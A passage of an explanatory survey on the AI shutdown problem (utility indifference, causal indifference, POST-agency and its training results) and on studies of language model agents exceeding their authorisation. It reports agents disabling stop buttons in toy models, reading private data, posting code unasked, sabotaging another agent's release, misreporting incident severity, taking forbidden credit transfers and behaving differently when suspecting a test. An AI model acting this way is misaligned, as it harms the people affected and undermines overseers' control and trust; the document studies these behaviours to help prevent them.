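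f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

If the robot leaves the button alone, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8. A stop is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as a finished count. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot now loses 1 by disabling it. Once the manager has pressed the button, the robot can no longer change the compensation, so it does best by shutting down properly.

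But suppose the robot can save 0.1 by dismantling the button's receiver, which uses a little power. A finished count is then worth 10.1, and the compensation makes a press worth 10.1 too, so the robot dismantles the receiver. A penalty for failing to stop makes no difference, because the compensation offsets it. If U_S is −100 when the robot can't stop, the compensation rises to 110.1 and the total is still 10.1. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the penalty. An agent like this, writing software for heavy machinery, would spend no time making the machines respond to the stop button.

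Their other objection is that the agent would arrange for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't make heads any more likely, just as refusing a banana doesn't prevent Cheryl's migraine. Soares and colleagues compare building it to the "managing the news" that critics object to in evidential decision theory.

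### Ignorance

A designer could also make the robot certain that nobody will press the button. Leaving the button alone would then be worth 10 and disabling it 9, the same as under utility indifference. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, until someone presses the button, an agent with utility indifference chooses as it would if it cared only about its normal task and believed that no press would come. Both agents rank actions by E[U_N | no press; a], so the robot that is certain no press will come also dismantles the receiver to save 0.1.

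The two robots are equivalent only in what they do before a press. The indifferent robot can know that a press is likely and change its behaviour when one comes. The ignorant robot gives a press zero probability, and conditioning on evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) adds that a false belief may be hard to instil and that the agent may later find out it is false. If the agent keeps the belief, it may distort its other beliefs to fit, for example by inventing laws of physics under which shutdown is impossible.

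Neither robot prepares for being stopped. Suppose each robot can count faster by first moving every crate into the aisles. Moving the crates is worth 10 if the robot finishes counting, but −20 if the manager stops it halfway, because the crates block the fire exits. Counting one shelf at a time is worth 9 if the robot finishes and 2 if the manager stops it. With a 0.5 chance of a stop, the expected values are −5 for moving the crates and 5.5 for counting shelf by shelf. Both robots ignore the possibility of a stop, compare 10 with 9, and move the crates.

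### Counterfactual planning

An agent can plan as if the shutdown button did nothing without believing that this is true. The agent in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses what it has learned to build a second world model that deliberately differs from the real world. It finds the best action in that model and performs it in the real world. Holtman illustrates this with a game in which a player adds the numbers on two dice. In the altered model, one die has a six on every side and the rest of the game stays the same.

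A designer could have the warehouse robot plan with a model in which pressing the button has no effect. Disabling the button then reduces its reward by 1 and achieves nothing, so the robot leaves it alone. In the real warehouse the button still works, and separate code can stop the robot when the manager presses it. This removes the robot's direct incentive to disable the button, which comes from what a press would do. Holtman uses the same approach for a terminal through which people can revise an agent's reward function, to suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate the revisions.

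Indirect incentives remain, because the planning model is otherwise still realistic. Dismantling the receiver saves 0.1 in that model too. If the manager could also cut the power at the fuse box, the robot would have a reason to lock the fuse-box room. The altered model may also create new incentives. A manager whose button did nothing would probably walk over to the robot, so a robot planning for that world might bar the door. The designer has to find and alter each of these routes, and protect the computer that builds the planning model.

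The planning model also determines how well the robot prepares for shutdown. If the button does nothing in the model, the robot moves the crates into the aisles. If the robot stops half the time in the model regardless of its actions, it counts shelf by shelf.

### Causal indifference

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has an agent prepare for both instructions without trying to affect which one it gets. As Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control*, the agent maximises

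E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

Utility indifference conditions on whether the manager presses the button, whereas this formula sets the press from outside. The two terms have fixed weights, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. It also gets no compensation if it can't stop. If failing to stop scores −100, the robot's options are:

| | No press | Press | Total |
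|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Disable it at a cost of 1 | 9 | −100 | −91 |
| Dismantle it to save 0.1 | 10.1 | −100 | −89.9 |

The robot now keeps the receiver. It also counts shelf by shelf, which totals 9 + 2 = 11, instead of moving the crates, which totals 10 − 20 = −10. It has no reason to build an arm that presses the button after tails, because setting "no press" from outside doesn't change the coin's chance of landing tails.

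### Leaving an instruction alone and following it

Causal indifference is a path-specific objective that ignores the path from the agent's earlier actions to the person's instruction. This removes the control incentive over that instruction, but an agent can lack this incentive and still not do what it is told. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might do nothing to discourage a user from ending the conversation but then open a new chat window when she does. A different chatbot might always stop when asked, but steer the conversation so that she never asks.

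Carey and Everitt call an agent *obedient* if setting its instruction to "stop" from outside would guarantee that it and any helpers shut down. This includes instructions the agent didn't expect and those it would normally have prevented.

Obedience is not enough if people don't give the instruction to shut down when they should. A person is *vigilant* if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects that letting the agent continue would be worse for her than shutting it down. An agent might also make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster. Carey and Everitt therefore require it to be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. They prove that if an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures her vigilance, she does at least as well, on average, as that neutral level.

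Causal indifference doesn't guarantee vigilance. In one example, manipulating an operator brings the AI a small reward of its own and may also keep him from asking for a shutdown he wants. Under either kind of indifference, the AI manipulates him and then obeys whatever he says. It has no incentive to change his instruction, but the manipulation can change it as a side effect. His expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if he had shut the AI down. An angry article chosen for today's clicks can change a user's politics in the same way.

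Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward under the constraints that the agent is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance. But the definitions of caution and vigilance depend on what is really good for the person, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could specify this would have little need for a stop button.

### When a press is evidence

These methods all treat the press as an interruption of the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that it is also evidence. If the manager urgently asks the robot to stop, she may know of a danger the robot has missed.

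Suppose there is a 0.5 probability of a gas leak that only the manager can detect, and continuing to run is worth 10 without a leak and −4 with one. If she presses the button exactly when there is a leak, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, as before. Disabling it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) − 1 = 2. The robot leaves the button alone because the manager's decision to press it depends on information the robot doesn't have.

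This depends on the robot's score counting the damage from a leak, and on the robot trusting the manager's judgement. If the score leaves that damage out, disabling the button is again worth 9. If the robot thinks she presses at random, it expects 3 from continuing after a press and 2 from stopping, so it ignores her. Soares and colleagues doubted this approach for a similar reason. An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might ask which drugs they find most satisfying, and still resist their attempts to switch it off.

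Thorstad replies that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning only if it were badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. This is a fair challenge to arguments that simply assume an agent like that. But people want a stop button partly in case training has produced such an agent by mistake.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes a safeguard that should work even for an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. A *trajectory* is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Under the safeguard, the agent has *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Among trajectories of the same length, it might prefer those with more paperclips. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, which Thornley takes to mean that it chooses between them at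 random.

This lack of preference is more robust than ordinary indifference. If the robot valued a stop and a finished count equally, any improvement to one would make the robot prefer it, which is why the payment for stopping had to be so precise. Thornley compares POST to a choice of ice cream. Someone might always take mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet pick at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Similarly, under POST, no improvement of any size creates a preference between different lengths.

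An agent that chose at random between being stopped and running on would be no use to the manager. Thornley's argument that a POST-agent would in fact allow shutdown every time has three steps:

1. Real choices are gambles over lengths. A competent agent never gives any length zero probability, so resisting and allowing shutdown lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities. The agent can therefore have a preference between them. Three further conditions on its preferences ensure that it still has none between gambles whose possible lengths differ.
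2. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Someone who is happy with any flavour won't bribe the ice cream seller to rig a wheel that picks one.
3. The agent has no preference between different lengths, so it won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*.

Suppose a paperclip maker can allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but raises the chance of a second step from 0.1 to 0.9.

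| | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that yields one more paperclip at each length.

The student in our first example used the same reasoning to argue against studying, and Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who makes the same mistake. Thornley replies that this reasoning fails only for someone who cares which column comes about. The student would rather pass than fail, but the POST-agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one.

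### Acting as if the lengths were fixed

Neutrality settles a choice only if one option is at least as good at every length and better at some. To be useful, an agent must also weigh a gain at one length against a loss at another. Thornley adds four conditions for this. The agent's preferences among gambles of any single length must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Its preferences must be transitive, and swapping one part of a gamble for another that it values equally must make no difference. It must also have a common scale for comparing gains at different lengths, which training can supply. The agent then chooses the option with the highest value of

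Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what option X leads to if the run has length i, and uᵢ is the utility of that. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. The agent acts as if it couldn't change them, although it may know perfectly well that it can.

For the warehouse robot, leaving the button alone scores 2 + 10 = 12 and disabling it scores 1 + 9 = 10. Counting shelf by shelf scores 11 and moving the crates scores −10, so the robot prepares for a stop. A designer who expects few early stops can change the scale so that the agent gives them less weight.

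Thornley's guarantee has a further condition: resisting must leave the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. He expects this to hold almost always, because resistance uses up resources. But if dismantling the receiver saves the robot 0.1, doing so scores 2.1 + 10.1 = 12.2, so the robot does it. Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. He suggests installing several separate buttons, since an agent that isn't trying to avoid shutdown is unlikely to block them all by chance.

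The agent may also take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks that if it resists and survives to the second step, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in that step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, such an attempt raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

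Ignoring the probability of shutdown also makes an agent reckless. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can either work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. It has a 0.99 chance of still running if it works and a 0.01 chance if it steals, so the expected totals are $100 and $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in one dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. This works for harms like a small theft, but not for irreversible ones.

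Neutral agents can also manage the news. They may gain by building a helper in advance that will resist shutdown only if things go well. Thornley expects the resources needed to build the helper to deter agents in most cases, and thinks that an agent indifferent to being caught would build it openly.

### Where the division goes

All the proposals keep the robot from spending resources to disable the button. They differ in which part of the agent treats the press as outside its influence, and in how the robot behaves when interference takes no resources or when it needs to prepare.

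| | Where the division is | Keeps a receiver that costs 0.1 to run | Keeps the aisles clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Beliefs | no | no |
| Utility indifference | Rewards | no | no |
| Counterfactual planning, with a button that does nothing | Planning model | no | no |
| Causal indifference | Rewards, with each instruction set from outside | yes | yes |
| POST-agency | Preferences | no | yes |

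Putting the division in the agent's beliefs makes them less accurate, and an agent that keeps learning may undo the division. Utility indifference doesn't change the agent's beliefs but needs a good estimate of the compensation for every action. In counterfactual planning, designers can inspect and change the division, but they have to think of every route to the button. Causal indifference does best in the table, but only because someone has written a U_S that counts blocked aisles and a missing receiver as bad. Soares and colleagues warn that even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent that is partway through constructing a building.

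POST is less demanding for the designer, because its main requirement doesn't mention human values. Thornley also argues that POST is easier to train into an agent than a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but pleasing her doesn't.

### Training agents to be neutral

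Thornley's training method, *DReST*, gives an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and does best by choosing at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way in grid worlds. The agents learned to vary the length and to pursue their goal well at each length.

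Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents with deep neural networks and to language models. In the grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by

−Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length),

which is highest when all the lengths are equally likely. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length of its run. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

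Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness overlooks gains the agent gives up. Suppose a run lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more and lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do so even if the extra steps led to a thousand coins. Both agents count as fully useful, because each collects every coin it can in the time it has. Missing the extra coins is a real loss when the added time would have been harmless, but an agent that never gave up such gains would also have a reason to delay shutdown when people wanted it to stop.

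The language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models. In the test, which was unlike their training, they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
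| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Cullen and colleagues regard this as early evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents. The result in the second row is impressive because the models hadn't practised that situation. But a neutral agent should never give something up to influence shutdown, and the trained models still did so with average probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23. They may have learned to choose at random more widely than intended, including when they should have refused every time. If so, further training in random choice might not be enough, and the models might also need practice at refusing these trades.

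## Language model agents that exceed their assignment

A *language model agent* is a language model connected to tools such as an inbox, a calendar or a payment system, which it uses to carry out someone's instructions. These agents often have far more access than a task requires, and they usually have to work out from a few sentences of ordinary language how much of it they may use.

Suppose an agent like the travel assistant moves the Lisbon meeting without asking. There are at least three possible explanations:

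- It misjudged the boundary and took the request to book a trip as permission to change the meeting.
- It recognised the boundary but crossed it because moving the meeting saved 200 euros.
- It had the information that it should leave the meeting alone, but this information didn't guide what it did.

Clearer instructions would help an assistant that misjudged the boundary. They would do less for one that crossed it to save money, and the traveller might have to remove that assistant's access to the email account. Neither remedy is sure to help an assistant that fails to use information it has. The email to the other participants looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to vary the conditions and see how the assistant's behaviour changes.

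### Overstepping in everyday tasks

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions lay outside it. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks.

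In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but hasn't authorised it to post there from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then gave the user the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have counted this as a success.

The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. The agent can also ask a simulated user, who refuses any proposal that goes too far. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. They ran these eight settings in three *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), for 6,864 runs in total.

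The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95% of their tasks, so skill at the task doesn't explain the differences between them. The overall rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

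The agents overstepped almost as often when the unauthorised action directly harmed someone's safety or privacy (17.9%) as when it didn't (20.8%), and the difference, measured across 91 matched pairs of tasks, could be due to chance. In 87 other pairs, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful results more than to stay within their authority. The first comparison supports this only weakly, but the second fits it, since developers train models to resist malicious instructions.

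Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and type of task. But the agents chose whether to ask, so something else about those runs may explain the lower rate. The simulated user was always available and never changed its mind.

These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the tasks are based on cases in which an agent had already done so. The rates may also leave out some overstepping, since the researchers counted only the actions they had listed for each task.

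### Shortcuts the agent doesn't need

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each have a slower permitted route and a tempting shortcut. They sort overstepping into four types:

- Data: the agent reads information the task doesn't call for.
- Tools: it uses a tool beyond those it may use.
- Scope: it does more than the user asked.
- Time: it carries on after its work should have ended.

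In one example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up email, and the agent already has the contact's record. An agent that oversteps also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Results from the permitted tools contain remarks that make these extra searches seem natural, but no instruction to do them.

The study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. Six of the models show the pattern:

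| | Finished the task | Overstepped | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that finished more tasks generally overstepped more. Llama-4-Maverick rarely finished a task, so its low rate of overstepping is not a sign of restraint. A user who wants the task finished within bounds would do better with the Mistral model than with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

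The most common type of overstepping involved data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read more than it should have in 45% of runs, while each of the other types occurred in about 13% to 15%. Agents tended to gather extra data early in a run and expand the task later. The three models that overstepped most did so consistently. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, they did so in about 83% to 86% of repeated runs on average.

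In 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most tasks didn't require it. But when a person checked a random sample of 20 tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them, so in some runs the agent may have had no good alternative.

Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how common the problem is. Their task selection also raises the rates of overstepping, because they tried each task on two models and kept it only if the models overstepped in at least two of the eight trial runs. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest rate in the final results.

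They also tested a harness in which the agent writes a plan before carrying it out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but largely because the agent achieved less. Among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%.

### Interfering with another agent's work

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put two copies of the same model on a shared system for releasing software. Each agent had written instructions that identified its own release, which made the other agent's release explicitly off limits. The system nevertheless allowed either agent to cancel or restart the other's work.

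Kanchi varied the reward. A release scores 100 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. Under the independent reward, an agent gets its own score. Under the competitive one, it gets

50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2.

An agent that is failing while the other agent succeeds gets 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels the other agent's work, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50. Under the independent reward, it would gain nothing by canceling that work.

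Kanchi also varied whether the agent saw the interfering action in a list of possible moves, and whether it saw the action's consequences. The agent had the tool for interfering in every condition. The table shows in how many of 52 runs the agent interfered.

| | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed, either reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent reward, action listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
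| Independent reward, action and consequences listed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive reward, action listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive reward, action and consequences listed | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Access alone didn't lead to interference here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never interfering to interfering every time, although its abilities and permissions stayed the same. In a smaller test elsewhere, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs without listing, so listing isn't strictly necessary. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of these runs, so it may not have had a workable alternative to give up.

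Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. Some of those runs didn't list the action, so the fairest comparison is the condition in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten runs and the newer models each interfered in none of ten. When the newer models explained why they refused, they mentioned harm or fairness in about 88% of the explanations and whose work it was in only about 28%. A model that refuses because of harm or fairness might still interfere if it expected interfering to help.

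### What enforcement changes

Kanchi tested two safeguards in a second setting, where each agent needed a shared slot to resolve a security incident before a deadline. There was enough time for both agents to use it. The first safeguard was a fixed rule that blocked any action on work assigned to the other agent. The second was a smaller model that reviewed each action before it happened.

Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. Either safeguard blocked all interference. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek V3.2 when there was no safeguard, and at most once when there was one.

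An agent could still delay the other by exaggerating how serious its own incident was, which moved it ahead in the queue. Neither safeguard stopped this, because the agent was changing only its own record. It happened in a few runs and led to one missed deadline. The reviewing model was also too strict in a separate demonstration, where it blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, because the action named that agent's incident.

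A rule about whose work an agent may touch prevents one way of doing harm. Kanchi suggests also checking what agents report about their own work.

### When the official route fails

If the theory of instrumental convergence is right, agents will often seek resources and resist shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests for these behaviours and related shortcuts in seven office-style computing tasks. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of credits. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can save a training run by requesting more time or by disabling the controls that would shut the run down.

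The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. The agents used the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The reported totals and differences between conditions give these counts, each out of 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
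| Same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague policy | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 cases came from conditions that permitted the shortcut, so they were not violations. In the five conditions that clearly forbade it, the agents used it in 54 of 1,050 runs, which is also 5.1%.

Blocking the official route raised the rate most, from 1.9% to 17.6%. Vague wording also raised it, but telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, agents used it often only when it was useful, which is the clearest evidence that they responded to its usefulness.

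Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used the shortcut. When the official route in the credits task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 instead reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

### Misjudgement or a useful crossing?

Agents sometimes exceed their assignment because they misjudge its limits. Vague wording more than tripled the use of shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Cao and colleagues base some of their boundaries on unstated professional norms, and careful people could disagree about whether drafting an email justifies reading old correspondence.

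Failure to distinguish the approved route from the shortcut is a poorer explanation when the agent has just seen the rule. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged that the agent took the shortcut to advance its task in 83. In 74 of those it tried the official route first, and in 69 it opened the policy or another document stating the rule before it acted. Opening a document doesn't guarantee understanding it, but an agent that turns to the shortcut only after the approved route fails is acting as if it sees a difference between them.

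Kanchi's results also fit the explanation that agents cross a boundary because crossing is useful. In the software release setting, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its relative standing in its reasoning in 347 of 396 cases of interference. However, Kanchi's design rewarded interference, so the results show that the models responded to an incentive they were given but leave open whether they would look for such incentives elsewhere.

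### Knowing without acting on it

An agent may also have the right information and fail to use it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, which it could see in full at every step. The researchers analysed 3,194 of its decisions.

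They trained *probes*, simple programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to estimate where the model placed itself and whether it had the key and the door was open. They also estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the value it loses by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs:

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the chosen action.

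Suppose the model believes that the door is open with probability 0.8. Going to the door is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is 8. Turning back is worth 3 either way. If the model turns back, its choice has an expected value 5 lower than going to the door, even if the door turns out to be shut.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The pattern was similar in the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was correct, so mistakes about the grid don't explain it. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

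Reasoning narrowed the gap, but not by giving the model a clearer internal representation of the grid. On grid states the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and 13.1% afterwards. The text of the reasoning did strongly influence the model's choice of move. Adding a sentence that endorsed its second choice changed its preferred move in every case where it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

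The study shows that correct information can fail to guide a model's action, and it offers a way to measure this, but it doesn't show how much of agents' overstepping this failure causes. The study used one small model, and its grid contains no permissions and nobody else's property. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The estimates of value were rough. Even after the model had reasoned, they predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new situations, while guessing among four moves would get about a quarter right.

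Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a more realistic setting, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently acted against people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

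This could be a failure to use what the model knew or a knowing choice. One way to investigate is to remind the agent of the boundary just before it acts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried something close to this with the two Gemini models on three tasks where the official route was blocked. The models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy, stating the boundary in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18.

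If a reminder works on an agent that has already read the policy, that suggests the agent wasn't using what it had read. But a reminder can also clarify the rule or make the agent think someone is checking. The approved way to report a problem worked too, which suggests that the agent also lacked an acceptable way to stop. Most of the remaining cases were in the credits task, where a transfer solved the problem at once.

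### Lessons from a chimp

People easily read motives into behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares tests for *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported feats such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange.

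Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that assumes they have beliefs and desires. They point to tests in which researchers tell a model to reach a goal at all costs, offer it an unethical way to do so, and then report that it schemed, when it may only have followed an instruction.

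They suggest telling the same story with harmless details. Suppose a researcher instructs a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would call this dangerous, but it has the same structure as some tests in which a model wavers between finishing its work and shutting down.

One reply is that a single alarming case is enough to show that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal risks, but they compare drawing conclusions from one to judging a tennis player by one wrong line call, when only a pattern of wrong calls would distinguish cheating from a mistake. They also accept that fast progress in AI sometimes justifies publishing early, but think researchers have put too much weight on speed.

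The 2026 studies address much of this criticism. They count specific actions over hundreds or thousands of runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues change one condition at a time and score the state of the files and accounts instead of the model's reasoning. Kanchi judges interference by who owned the work and whether it changed, without inferring intent. None of these measurements depends on the agent scheming, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

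The criticism still applies to the incentives in some tests. An agent that receives a competitive reward and then sees sabotage listed with its payoff may reasonably take this as a hint. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that calling agents "rogue" after an incident also distracts investigators from how a company designed the system and what its managers decided. Kanchi's results support them, because changing what the designer listed was enough to start or stop the interference.

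### Agents that suspect a test

All these measurements depend on an agent behaving in a test roughly as it would at work. But models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and it may become harder to tell how this affects them. Based on pre-release model tests, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

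Models rarely expressed such suspicions in *Instrumental Choices*, perhaps because the tasks looked like ordinary work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and the agent avoided the shortcut in ten of those 11. They searched the models' replies and readable reasoning, so they would have missed any suspicion that a model didn't express.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules because it thinks someone is watching, which makes the measured rate of rule-breaking too low, or break them because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which makes the rate too high. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was acting against were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were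 real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may have recognised that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or improved training explains why newer models behaved better. Kanchi raises the same doubt about Claude Opus 5.5's refusals to interfere, but regards Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals as less open to it.

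Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than overall rates. If agents were equally suspicious of being tested whether or not a permitted shortcut was useful, suspicion alone can't explain why they used it 17 times in one condition and once in the other. The comparison with the blocked route is less reliable, because an obstacle with a forbidden way around it may look like a test. In one such run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test.
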